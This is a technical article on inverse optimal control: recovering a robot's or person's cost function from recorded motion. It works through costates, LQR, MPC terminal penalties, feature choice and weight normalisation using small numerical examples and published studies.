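# Inverse optimal control: learning a robot's cost function from behaviour

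## The planning problem and its inverse

Ordinary optimal control starts from a cost, a number that scores a whole motion, and looks for the motion with the lowest score. Inverse optimal control is a family of methods that work backwards from a motion to the cost it minimises. For example, an engineer records how a person reaches for a cup, assumes that the reach minimised some cost, and looks for that cost. Roboticists usually assume that people trade success at the task against effort in a consistent way. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (2026) lists uses for the recovered costs, from predicting human motion to transferring skills.

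### The forward problem

A robot at time step t has a state x_t, the list of numbers that fixes its situation. For an arm these are the joint angles and the joint velocities. Angles alone would not do, because an arm passing through a position quickly has a different future from an arm at rest there. The controller chooses an input u_t, such as the motor torques, and the dynamics f turn state and input into the next state:

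x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

The sequence of states and inputs is a trajectory, and the number of steps is the horizon. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, score a trajectory with a formula that is common in this literature:

J(θ) = Σ_{t=0..T} θᵀφ(x_t, u_t) + h(x_{T+1})

Here φ is a list of features chosen in advance, such as squared torque, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The sum is the running cost, which accrues at every step. The last term, h, is the final-state penalty, which applies only to the state where the motion ends. A typical choice is the squared distance from that state to a goal. The forward problem is to find the inputs u_0, …, u_T that minimise J from a fixed starting state x_0.

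The steps cannot be optimised independently. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that changing one input alters every later state, so the merit of an input depends on all the states it influences. A real robot also has torque limits and obstacles to avoid, which add further constraints.

### Four moves towards a goal

A very small example shows most of the machinery. A point on a line starts at 0, has its goal at 1 and makes four moves, so x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t and T = 3. Each move costs θ times its squared length, and missing the goal costs w times the squared miss:

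J = θ(u_0² + u_1² + u_2² + u_3²) + w(1 − x_4)²

The end point depends only on the sum of the moves. For any fixed sum, the squares add up to least when the moves are equal (replace two unequal moves by two copies of their average, and the sum stays put while the squares shrink). So the best plan has four equal moves u, and the cost becomes 4θu² + w(1 − 4u)². Its derivative vanishes when θu = w(1 − 4u), which gives

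u = w/(θ + 4w)

With w = 1 and θ = 1, every move is 0.2 and the point ends at 0.8. It stops short of the goal because going further would add more to the cost of moving than it would take off the cost of the miss. The plan costs 0.16 for moving and 0.04 for the miss, for a total of 0.20, whereas reaching the goal in four moves of 0.25 costs 0.25. With θ = 4, the moves shrink to 0.125 and the point ends at 0.5, halfway to the goal.

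### Optimality conditions and the costate

Most robots allow no such shortcut. The general method treats the dynamics as constraints and attaches a multiplier λ_{t+1} to each of them, which gives the Lagrangian

L = Σ_{t=0..T} [θᵀφ(x_t, u_t) + λ_{t+1}ᵀ(f(x_t, u_t) − x_{t+1})] + h(x_{T+1})

For any motion that obeys the dynamics the added terms are zero, so L equals J. At a lowest-cost trajectory there are multipliers for which L is flat in every state and every input. Differentiating with respect to the final state, the earlier states and the inputs, in that order, yields the optimality conditions:

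λ_{T+1} = ∇h(x_{T+1})

λ_t = ∇_x[θᵀφ(x_t, u_t)] + (∂f/∂x)ᵀλ_{t+1}, for t = T, …, 1

0 = ∇_u[θᵀφ(x_t, u_t)] + (∂f/∂u)ᵀλ_{t+1}, for t = 0, …, T

Optimisation texts call these the KKT conditions, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, and control theorists associate them with Pontryagin. The multiplier λ_t, called the costate, measures how much the cost still to come would change if the state at step t shifted slightly. The first two equations determine it backwards from the end of the motion. The third requires that, at the optimum, any increase in immediate cost from a slight change of input is exactly offset by a decrease in later cost, and vice versa.

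In the four-move problem the running cost does not depend on the state and ∂f/∂x = 1, so the costate has the same value at every step, λ = −2w(1 − x_4). When θ = w = 1, the point ends at 0.8 and λ = −0.4. This satisfies the condition on the input, 2θu + λ = 0, since 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. Starting at 0.01 instead of 0 lowers the best achievable cost from 0.2 to 0.19602, or by about 0.4 per unit of starting position, which is consistent with λ = −0.4.

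The backward pass is also useful for plans that aren't optimal. Lee shows that for any trial motion, the right-hand side of the third equation is the gradient of the total cost with respect to the input at each step. A solver can therefore work out how to improve every input at once from one forward simulation and one backward sweep. For example, four trial moves of 0.25 reach the goal exactly, so λ = 0 and the gradient at each step is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Because the gradient is positive, every move should be shorter.

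These equations hold at every smooth, unconstrained optimum, but they can also hold at points that are not optimal. In the four-move problem they hold only at the minimum because the cost is a convex quadratic. Lee gives the example of a pendulum whose cost is lowest when it stands upright. If the pendulum hangs at rest with no torque, all the conditions hold because the slope of the angle cost is zero at the bottom, yet over a long enough horizon swinging it up has a far lower total cost. Several inverse methods check only these equations, so behaviour can pass the check without being optimal.

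### LQR and MPC

When the dynamics are linear, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, and the costs are quadratic, with xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step and xᵀSx at the end, the forward problem has an exact solution, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The best input is a linear function of the current state, u_t = −K_t x_t. The gains K_t come from a backward recursion, the Riccati equation. It starts from P_{T+1} = S and computes K_t = (R + BᵀP_{t+1}B)⁻¹BᵀP_{t+1}A and then P_t = Q + AᵀP_{t+1}(A − BK_t), where x_tᵀP_t x_t is the cost still to come. The four-move problem becomes an LQR problem if the state is defined as the displacement from the goal. For θ = w = 1 the gains are 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The point covers a fifth of the distance to the goal, then a quarter of what remains, then a third, then half, so each move is 0.2. The gains also apply when the point is off the planned path. If something knocks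 it back to 0 after its first move, using the gains produces three moves of 0.25 and ends at 0.75, while replaying the rest of the old plan ends at 0.6.

Model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control, gets feedback by measuring and replanning at every step. The controller estimates the current state, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and applies only the first input. Any solver can do the planning, so MPC can deal with nonlinear dynamics and with torque limits, which LQR cannot include. But the resulting motion need not match any single plan. If the point were controlled this way with a four-move horizon, it would always cover a fifth of the remaining distance, moving 0.2, then 0.16, 0.128 and about 0.102. After four moves it would be at 0.59 instead of 0.8. Someone who mistook this recording for a single four-move plan would find no positive θ and w that fit it, because every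 optimal plan has equal moves.

### Turning the problem round

The inverse problem is to recover an unknown cost from one or more recorded trajectories, given the dynamics and the features φ. This means finding weights θ for which the recordings minimise J(θ). In the small example, if w = 1 is known, the formula for the optimal move rearranges to θ = 1/u − 4, so moves of 0.2 imply θ = 1 and moves of 0.125 imply θ = 4.

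With several weights, noisy recordings and a demonstrator who is not quite optimal, no such line exists. How to treat the final-state penalty h is also open. Jin and colleagues allow for a known h, no h, or an h whose own weights are learned along with θ. Some answers are worthless, such as setting every weight to zero, which makes every motion cost nothing and therefore optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) warned in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* that a free enough choice of cost can make even an unstable system count as optimal. Any useful version of the problem therefore has to restrict the allowed costs.

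### Kalman's question

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints, and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices, or costs, that make a given control law optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with constant coefficients, a constant linear control law, measurable states, a single input and quadratic costs.

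Kalman's central theorem concerns the return difference. To measure it, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a sine wave at the cut, and compares it with the wave that returns. The return difference at that frequency is the difference between the two waves per unit of signal sent. He proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. This means the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the components.

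A one-dimensional case shows how much the theorem excludes. Kalman worked in continuous time, so consider the unstable system ẋ = x + u with the control law u = −kx. Any gain k above 1 stabilises it. For the cost ∫(qx² + u²)dt, the LQR equations give q = k(k − 2), so a gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the system, but it would need q = −0.75, a cost that rewards error, and its return difference is smaller than one at every frequency. A controller can therefore stabilise a system without being optimal for any sensible cost of the assumed form, and so can a person. Fitting a cost to behaviour assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some such cost.

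Other control theorists soon relaxed Kalman's assumptions. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reviewed their work and extended it to nonlinear systems with several inputs. One of the results he reviewed, by Suga, exposed a difficulty that has never gone away. For a mass that a force pushes along a line, Suga found that the running cost

position² + a · position · velocity + velocity² + force²

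leads to the same control law whatever the number a. The reason is simple. Position times velocity integrates to half the change in squared position, and that change is the same for every motion from a given start that comes to rest at the target. Yokoyama complained that Suga's examples tended to be unrealistic, since nothing kept the running cost from going negative. The objection is fair for large a. For any a between −2 and 2, however, the cost is never negative, and the control law still cannot reveal which a produced it. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral costs to share one optimal feedback law.

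### The first human subjects

Within about a year of Kalman's paper, Obermayer and Muckler had applied the idea to people in a report for NASA. They studied operators in tracking tasks, who watch an error on a display and work a control to cancel it. They took linear models that other researchers had already fitted to such operators, treated each model as an optimal control law, and inverted Kalman's LQR solution to find the weights. They set the final-state weight to zero because the operators hadn't been told to finish in any particular state, fixed the weight on control effort at 1, and ignored the operators' reaction delay. For the simplest model, with gain k and decay rate a, the weight on squared error is k(k + 2a), which is the formula from the unstable example with the sign of the dynamics reversed.

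The results were poor. For the simplest models, the computed weight on error ranged from about 7 to about 507 across the test conditions, too widely to suggest a shared standard. For more complex models, some weights were negative, which would imply that the operator preferred larger errors. In all eight cases built on one set of data, the weight on the third state variable had the wrong sign. Obermayer and Muckler suspected the models more than the operators. The models that gave these results responded to only some of the state variables, and in one case the researchers recovered an acceptable cost by adding a moderate response to a missing variable. They generally had only one subject per condition, so their data could not establish whether the models were at fault.

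They did give a good argument for trying to infer the cost function. Operators change their behaviour when the machine they control changes, so a model of that behaviour fitted on one machine fails on the next. They proposed that the operator may be pursuing the same criterion throughout, but need different behaviour to satisfy it on different machines.

### Why learn a cost and not a motion

Roboticists learn costs for much the same reason. Jin and colleagues describe the usual practice as first learning an objective from demonstrations, then using it for planning or control. If a demonstrator with θ = w = 1 starts at 0 and makes four moves of 0.2, a robot that copies those moves from 0.5 ends at 1.3, well past the goal. A robot that has learned the cost can minimise it from the new start, which gives four moves of 0.1 and takes it to 0.9. Learning the cost also helps when the robot has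 a different body. If each unit of input moves the robot twice as far, copying the demonstrator's inputs takes it from 0 to 1.6, while minimising the cost again gives inputs of about 0.118 and takes it to about 0.94.

Someone who only needs a controller for one fixed machine may not need to learn a cost, and can instead fit a policy, a rule from states to inputs, directly to the demonstrations. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) does this, but uses Kalman's theory to require that the fitted policy be optimal for some LQR problem. This constraint helps guard against the instability that ordinary imitation is prone to when there are few demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related approach developed in computer science, does aim to recover a cost, or its negative, a reward.

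The advantage of a learned cost depends on the assumption that the demonstrator would have kept the same cost from the new start or in the new body, which cannot be tested with the original recordings. If the demonstrator made short moves because they were carrying a full glass, a robot with empty hands will still move with caution it does not need.

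## Building the running cost from features and weights

A robot can learn to move slowly with a full glass only if some term in its cost depends on the glass, such as the tilt of the water's surface. Somebody must choose these terms before learning starts, and most inverse methods then combine them as the weighted sum θᵀφ(x, u).

### Why a weighted sum

A weighted sum has one unknown per feature, whereas a search over all functions of state and input would have infinitely many, which a few recordings could never determine. The acceptable weights also form a convex region, because a motion that has the lowest cost under two sets of weights also has the lowest cost under any average of the two.

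The bigger advantage is that the optimality conditions are linear in the unknown weights θ and costates λ, even for a robot with very nonlinear dynamics. Once a motion has been recorded, the derivatives of the features and of the dynamics are known numbers, and the unknowns appear only multiplied by those numbers. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) uses this linearity to collect the conditions into one matrix equation.

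The four-move example shows the effect once it has a second feature. Let each step also cost b times the squared distance still to go, write a for the weight on squared moves, and set w = 1:

J = Σ_{t=0..3} [a u_t² + b(1 − x_t)²] + (1 − x_4)²

Suppose the recorded moves are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so that each covers half of the remaining distance. Eliminating the costate from the optimality conditions leaves

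a(u_{t−1} − u_t) = b(1 − x_t), for t = 1, 2, 3

a u_3 = 1 − x_4

With the recorded values, the first line becomes 0.25a = 0.5b, 0.125a = 0.25b and 0.0625a = 0.125b, which all give b = a/2. The last equation gives a = 1, so b = 0.5. Finding these values did not require planning any motions.

### Three feature sets

For a robot arm the list can be very short. Jin and colleagues simulated an arm with two links moving in a vertical plane, and gave it the running cost

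0.6τ_1² + 0.4τ_2²

where τ_1 and τ_2 are the torques at the two joints. The arm had one second, in 2,000 steps, to get from one resting pose to another, and the final pose was a hard constraint. No feature mentions speed or smoothness. The shape of the motion comes entirely from the arm's mechanics and the price of torque.

Researchers who study human reaching use longer lists, because they don't know what people minimise. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* compares one cost from each of three classes: squared joint jerk (jerk is the rate of change of acceleration), the absolute work done by the muscle torques, and squared torque change. According to *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, costs based on motion alone reproduce many observed movements but ignore the anatomy of the arm, so researchers proposed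 costs based on torque. Some researchers justify the torque-change cost as a way to limit wear on muscles and joints.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses seven features for a shoulder and elbow. In the table, q, v and a are the joint angles, velocities and accelerations, V is the hand's velocity, τ is the joint torques, and M is the arm's inertia matrix.

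| Feature | Cost per unit of time |
|---|---|
| Hand velocity | VᵀV |
| Energy | absolute value of vᵀτ |
| Geodesic (twice the kinetic energy) | vᵀM(q)v |
| Joint acceleration | aᵀa |
| Joint torque change | squared rate of change of τ |
| Joint velocity | vᵀv |
| Joint torque | τᵀτ |

Vehicles often need features that depend on place. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, taught a simulated quadrotor to fly through two gates, using a handful of positions that it should pass. Its running cost was a general quadratic in the position (x, y, z), plus a fixed charge for thrust u:

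p_1x² + p_2y² + p_3z² + p_4x + p_5y + p_6z + p_7xy + p_8xz + p_9yz + 0.1‖u‖²

The final-state penalty was also fixed, at 10 times the squared distance from the landing point, plus 5 times the squared speed, 100 times an attitude error and 5 times the squared rotation rate. The nine weights therefore mainly affect the route rather than the landing point. The linear terms let the weights place the lowest-cost region anywhere, because p_1x² + p_4x has its minimum at x = −p_4/(2p_1) when p_1 is positive. The cost is still linear in the weights.

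Quadratics are a natural default when nobody knows which features matter. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with all linear and quadratic terms of a state with d components, which gives d + d(d+1)/2 features. Three coordinates give nine, as above, but the quadrotor's full state of 13 numbers would give 104, so the method then selects a subset.

### Scale and normalisation

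Doubling the whole cost function, including the final-state penalty, doubles the cost of every motion, so the same motion remains optimal. Behaviour can therefore determine the weights only up to a positive factor. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) points out that adding a constant has no effect either. A constant feature is therefore useless unless the motion's duration is also free to vary. Researchers normalise the weights to get a single answer and to rule out all-zero weights.

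Many methods require the weights to sum to one, as Jin and colleagues did for the two-link arm. If no weight may be negative, this excludes only the all-zero answer, because any other weights can be rescaled to sum to one. If negative weights are allowed, as they are for the quadrotor, it also excludes weights whose sum is zero or negative. Weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero, so they cannot be rescaled to sum to one. Weights of 1 and −3 sum to −2, and dividing them by −2 gives −0.5 and 1.5, which reverses every preference.

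Requiring the weight vector θ to have length one allows every direction, including those with negative weights. But θ and −θ both have length one, and a motion that satisfies the optimality conditions for one also satisfies them for the other, with the sign of the costate reversed. The recorded motion may minimize the cost under one and maximize it under the other, so the sign of θ needs a separate check.

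The third common choice is to fix one weight, usually the one on effort. Obermayer and Muckler did this in the 1960s, and Jin and colleagues fixed the torque weight of another simulated arm at 0.5. *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this choice as without loss of generality, which is true only if the true weight is positive. If the demonstrator gives effort zero weight, the other weights would have to grow without limit. In the four-move example, the fixed final-state penalty set the scale in the same way.

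Fixing the effort weight also has a mathematical benefit. For linear dynamics with input limits, convex features, nonnegative weights and a fixed effort weight σ, Yu and Wang (2026) prove in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* that each set of weights has exactly one best motion. They also prove that a small change in the weights changes that motion by at most a constant multiple of the change in weights. The constant is proportional to 1/σ, so the guarantee weakens as σ decreases.

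Units cause a different problem, which normalisation does not remove. In the four-move example, the weights are 0.667 for effort and 0.333 for distance when rescaled to sum to one. If the engineer measures the distance to the goal in centimetres but the moves in metres, the distance feature becomes 10,000 times larger and its weight 10,000 times smaller. The rescaled weights are then 0.99995 and 0.00005. The behaviour is identical, but a reader would conclude that distance hardly matters.

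It is safer to compare each feature's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its total. Mehrdad and colleagues plot these contributions next to the weights. In the example, effort contributes 0.33 and distance 0.66. Even this comparison needs care, since 0.5 of the 0.66 comes from the starting position, which no plan can avoid. Large differences in units also make the equations numerically fragile, and they distort any method that penalises large weights, because features with small values need large weights. Dividing each feature by a typical value beforehand avoids most of these problems.

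### Missing, redundant and irrelevant features

Someone who left the distance feature out of the four-move example would still get an answer. Every optimal plan would have four equal moves, and the one closest to the recording has moves of 0.234. The formula θ = 1/u − 4 turns that into an effort weight of 0.27, although the true weight is 1. The reduced cost gives the point no reason to get close early, so only cheap effort can explain how far it travelled. A missing feature can thus corrupt the weights on the features that are present. The one visible symptom is a poor fit, here a first move of 0.234 where the recording has 0.5. (Methods that work from the optimality conditions can also detect the gap with a rank test, if the recording is long enough.)

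Redundant features cause the opposite problem, in which the cost fits the behaviour well but its weights are arbitrary. Suga's family of costs was an early example, and the seven reaching features include another. For a single joint that swings horizontally without friction, the inertia is constant, so hand velocity, joint velocity and the geodesic feature are all multiples of the same quantity, and joint torque is a multiple of joint acceleration. Only four of the seven features are then distinct, and no recording of that joint can determine how to divide the weight among the redundant ones. When the shoulder and elbow move together, these features can be told apart because the arm's inertia changes with the elbow angle, but features that are nearly redundant still leave the weights sensitive to noise.

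Jin and colleagues prove that, under the conditions they use, if two different combinations of the candidate features both explain the motion, the weights are not unique, however long the recording is. This limits the usual advice to include every feature that might matter.

Irrelevant features do much less harm. Jin and colleagues added the cubes and fourth powers of the torques to the two squared torques that had generated their simulated arm's motion. With slight noise and no extra features, their method needed about 101 of the 2,000 time steps on average to recover the weights. With all four extra features it needed about 414, and the relative error in the weights rose from 0.0017 to only 0.0032. However, the simulation included the right features, which nobody can be sure of with human data.

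### Testing a feature set before trusting its weights

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a way to test the features without first choosing the weights. They consider every set of nonnegative weights that sum to one and find the best motion for each. These motions, which they call the set of global minimisers, are all the motions that the features can explain. The test measures the distance from the recorded motion to the nearest member of this set. If this distance is large, the features need redesigning, whatever weights a learning method returns. In the four-move example, with the final-state penalty held fixed, the recording is 0.335 from the nearest plan that effort alone can explain. Adding the distance feature reduces this to zero.

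For convex features and constraints, it is easy to check whether the distance is exactly zero, because the check is a linear program in the weights. Computing a nonzero distance is hard because the set can have a complicated shape, so Bečanović and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on it. The upper bound comes from a bilevel search that finds a nearby minimiser. For quadratic features, the lower bound comes from a relaxed version of the problem that a standard solver can handle. The lower bound is more useful for rejecting features, since it proves that no choice of weights could come closer.

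They tested this on small artificial problems. The main one used five quadratic features in the plane and 100 noisy copies of a test point outside the set of minimisers. A brute-force search found that the true mean distance from the copies to the set was 4.09. The bilevel search also gave 4.09, and the lower bound was 3.78. They also tried a residual method, introduced by Keshavarz and colleagues in 2011, that picks the weights that violate the optimality conditions least. The minimisers for those weights were 6.98 away on average, about 70% further than necessary. A poor fit from a residual method may therefore be due to the method rather than the features, and the lower bound helps to tell which.

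The evidence is limited because all 100 points surround a single location, and an arm with nonlinear dynamics falls outside the convex theory. Also, the test can only rule out a list of features, not confirm it. Adding a feature can never shrink the set of minimisers, so a long enough list will pass even if it contains nothing the demonstrator cares about.

### Weights that change during the motion

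People may care about different things at different moments, such as speed early in a reach and accuracy near the end, so researchers let the weights vary in time. In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) estimated weights in a window that slides along the recording, and applied this to standing broad jumps to targets at three distances. In *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Time-Varying Cost Weights*, Cao, Luo and Quan (2024) updated the weights during the motion, and tested their method in simulation.

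Others divide the motion into sections and give each its own weights. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) did this with recordings of people pointing at a bar. It used seven features, so one section has 7 weights, six have 42 and eight have 56. On the training trials, the average error in the joint angles was 10.4 degrees with one section, 6.4 with six and 5.6 with eight. When the same weights were used to predict a second person, the errors were 11.5, 7.9 and 8.2 degrees. Letting the weights vary clearly helped, but going from six sections to eight improved only the fit to the first person.

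In 2026 Mehrdad and colleagues went much further, using a new set of weights for roughly every two samples and data from 15 people. When they fitted each person and starting posture separately, the average error was 9.59 degrees. It was 15.44 degrees with the fixed weights from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), by Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, who had collected the recordings. Those fixed weights came from a different fitting method, so not all of the improvement comes from letting the weights vary over time. Mehrdad and colleagues also learned one time-varying cost for all people and postures, and reported that it cut the error by 27%. However, their figures for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, a reduction closer to a fifth.

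The two costs also explain reaching differently. Berret and colleagues found that energy was important, whereas in the newer fits joint acceleration dominates, with a weight that is high at the start and end of the reach and low in the middle. Mehrdad and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the older normalisation, which measures the other weights relative to one pivot weight. However, rescaling alone cannot change the ratios between weights unless the pivot's true weight is zero. They also suggest, more convincingly, that many combinations of features fit about equally badly when errors are this large.

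The acceleration weight may rise and fall because the seven features do not include jerk, which would be a simpler explanation than changing priorities. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* notes that minimising squared acceleration with a constant weight gives an implausible acceleration profile, while minimising jerk gives more realistic movements. For one coordinate moving from rest to rest in a fixed time, let s be time scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the weight on squared acceleration is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), the optimal movement is exactly the minimum-jerk one. That weight is high at both ends and low in the middle, as in the data. An arm with two joints and seven features is more complicated, but the varying weight could be making up for the missing jerk feature.

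The four-move example shows why this matters. If the distance feature is dropped again but the effort weight can change from move to move, weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 fit the recording perfectly. After a disturbance, the robot would still cover half of the remaining distance at every move, as it would under the original cost. The original cost implies that the demonstrator wants to be near the goal, while the time-varying cost implies that effort is penalised more heavily with each move. The two costs predict different behaviour only in new conditions. A robot that moves twice as far per unit of input would cover 73% of the distance on its first move under the original cost and 52% under the time-varying one. If the robot had six moves, the time-varying cost would have no weights for the last two.

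### Parameters inside the features, and neural networks

Some features have unknown parameters in addition to their weights. To keep a robot away from an obstacle, an engineer might use a bump-shaped feature, exp(−‖r − c‖²/s²), where r is the robot's position and the centre c and width s are unknown. The learned parameters are still easy to interpret, since c is a place and s is a size. But the optimality conditions are no longer linear in all the unknowns, and a search can stop at a poor local optimum. A common workaround is to use many bumps with fixed centres and widths and learn one weight for each, which restores linearity but needs more data.

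The signs of the weights also matter. Jin and colleagues tried features based on the distance to obstacles in the quadrotor task. The total squared error between the flight and the desired positions was 13.4 with four unrestricted weights, but 112.4 when they forced the weights to be nonnegative. A positive weight on distance from an obstacle gives positions near the obstacle a lower cost, so a robot that should stay clear may need a negative weight.

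A neural network removes the need to choose features. In the same work, Jin and colleagues compared two costs for an arm reaching towards a goal. One had four weights, on each joint's squared distance from its goal angle and its squared velocity. The other was a small network with 40 parameters. After training, they started the arm from a new position and measured its final distance from the goal state. With eight training positions, the arm finished 0.00388 away with the four-weight cost, almost as close as with the true cost (0.00347). The network's best result was 0.238.

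The comparison favours the four weights, because a cost of exactly that form generated the training positions. But it also shows the benefit of features. The four-weight cost contains the goal from the outset, and with just one training position it brought the arm within 0.00604 of the goal. The network had to learn the goal from the data. When all five of its training positions came from early in the motion, the arm ended 1.375 from the goal, and when one of the five was at the goal, it ended 0.446 away. Guided cost learning, a method from inverse reinforcement learning, trains cost networks on a larger scale. A network's individual parameters have no meaning of their own, so an engineer has to run the robot and watch it to find out what the learned cost favours.

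## What the final-state penalty does

A running cost does not have to favour the goal at all. In one test, Jin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that starts out hanging straight down, at angle 0, and should swing up to angle π. Its running cost gives a weight of 0.5 to each of four features: the squared angle, the angle itself, the squared angular velocity and the squared torque. The two angle terms together are lowest at −0.5 radians, not far from hanging, and at the top they come to about 6.5 per step. All of the pull towards the top comes from the final-state penalty

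h = 10(α − π)² + 10α̇²

where α is the angle in the last state and α̇ the angular velocity. A pendulum that ended at rest at the bottom would pay about 99. The second term is needed because a pendulum that passes the top at full speed has not really arrived.

The penalty is traded off against the running cost, so its weight w determines how close to the goal the motion ends. In the four-move example, the point stops short of the goal by θ/(θ + 4w). With θ = 1, this gap is 0.2 for w = 1, about 0.024 for w = 10 and about 0.0025 for w = 100. Each further tenfold increase in w makes the gap about ten times smaller, but no finite w removes it.

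### Soft penalties and hard goals

An engineer who needs the robot to arrive exactly can drop h and impose the end state as a constraint. The four moves are then 0.25 each, and there is no penalty weight to choose. However, a feasible plan may not exist. If the motor cannot move the point more than 0.2 per step, no four-move plan reaches the goal. With a soft penalty, even a heavy one such as w = 10, the solver still returns four moves of 0.2, and the point gets to 0.8. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a hard end constraint can require a longer horizon for this reason. In this example, the horizon would have to be five moves.

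The choice also changes the costate at the end of the motion. Lee derives the possible cases from a single requirement. At an optimum, a small permitted shift z of the final state must leave the Lagrangian unchanged to first order, which means that

(∇h(x_{T+1}) − λ_{T+1})ᵀz = 0

If the final state is free, this equation has to hold for every z, so λ_{T+1} = ∇h(x_{T+1}), which is the condition that starts the backward pass. A hard goal fixes the final state, so z can only be 0. The equation then holds for any λ_{T+1}, and the solver has to find the value that makes the motion reach the goal.

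A constraint can also fix only part of the final state, as when a person has to touch a bar but may touch it anywhere along its length. For a constraint ψ(x_{T+1}) = 0, Lee's condition becomes λ_{T+1} = ∇h + (∂ψ/∂x)ᵀν, with an unknown multiplier ν. If the state is the hand's position and h is zero, the costate has no component along the bar, because sliding along it still satisfies the constraint, but its component towards the bar can take any value.

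In the four-move example, the condition on the input, 2θu + λ = 0, gives a costate of λ = −0.5θ under a hard goal. Under a soft penalty, λ approaches the same value as w grows. For θ = 1, λ is −0.4 when w = 1 and about −0.488 when w = 10.

### The cost beyond the horizon

In MPC the robot keeps moving after the last state of the plan, so h has a second job. It has to stand in for all the cost that the plan leaves out. Lee shows with a very small system what happens when nothing does this job. Let

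x_{t+1} = Ax_t + u_t, with A > 1

so that the state grows if the controller does nothing. The controller looks one step ahead and charges qx² + ru² for the current step only. The input cannot change the current state, and the next state costs nothing, so the best input is zero. Replanning does not help, because the controller reaches the same conclusion at every step while the state runs away.

Adding a penalty sx² on the next state changes the best input to

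u = −As/(r + s) · x

and the next state becomes Ar/(r + s) times the current one. This factor is below one, and the system therefore stable, exactly when s > r(A − 1).

The value of s also affects the controller's total cost. The table lists this cost, the sum of x² + u² over all later steps, for A = 2, q = r = 1 and a starting state of x = 1.

| Penalty weight s | Next state, as a multiple of the current one | Total cost |
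|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 6.78 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.33 |
| 4.24 | 0.38 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 4.45 |
| Hard constraint: next state is 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The best weight, s = 4.24, equals the total cost it produces. With this weight, the penalty sx² is exactly the cost the controller will still incur from state x, so a one-step plan is as good as an infinitely long one. For linear systems without constraints, this weight is the steady-state solution of the Riccati equation, and Lee shows that MPC with this penalty reproduces the infinite-horizon LQR whatever its horizon. In an exercise in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, students switch to this penalty and explain why the total cost falls. According to the same text, forcing the plan to end at the target corrects short-sightedness but makes the controller suboptimal. In the table, the total cost is 18%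 higher with this hard constraint than with the best penalty, because the controller cancels the whole error at once even though a gentler correction would have a lower total cost.

A longer horizon makes the penalty less important. If the same controller has no penalty but plans two steps ahead, the state neither grows nor shrinks. Planning three steps ahead halves the state at each time step, planning four shrinks it to 0.4 of its value, and planning five shrinks it to 0.385, while the optimal controller shrinks it to 0.382. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, proved that for a class of stabilisation problems the error in the control shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, even with no penalty, provided that the system starts close enough to its target and the controller does not replan too often. Their proof starts by observing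 that replacing the true remaining cost with another penalty changes only the optimality condition that sets the costate at the end of the horizon.

Early designs forced each plan to end near the target. Later ones used a penalty instead, and researchers then found that some systems need neither. The end of the plan still matters when the controller has limits, because a plan can finish in a state from which every continuation breaks a limit. Lee gives two conditions that are together sufficient to prevent this. The plan must end in a region where a simple backup controller can stay without breaking any limit, and under that controller the penalty must fall at every step by at least the step's running cost. Lee warns that an arbitrary large penalty is no substitute for checking these conditions.

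A heavier penalty can nevertheless bring the plan's final state into a required region from more starts, without a constraint. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) uses the cost of a further stretch of planned motion as its penalty and multiplies it by a factor of at least one. Nothing forces the plan to end in the safe region, but it does so from every start whose optimal cost is low enough, and increasing the factor enlarges this set of starts. The four-move example shows the same effect. Suppose the plan has to end within 0.05 of the goal. With θ = w = 1, the point covers four fifths of the distance, so it ends close enough only from starts up to 0.25 away. Raising w to 10 extends this limit to 2.05.

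### Learning terminal weights for a walking robot

Nobody can write down the exact cost beyond the horizon for a humanoid robot, so engineers usually tune the penalty by hand. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes the penalty during the motion, with one step of a Riccati recursion at each control step. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) learns the penalty from data, using a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid.

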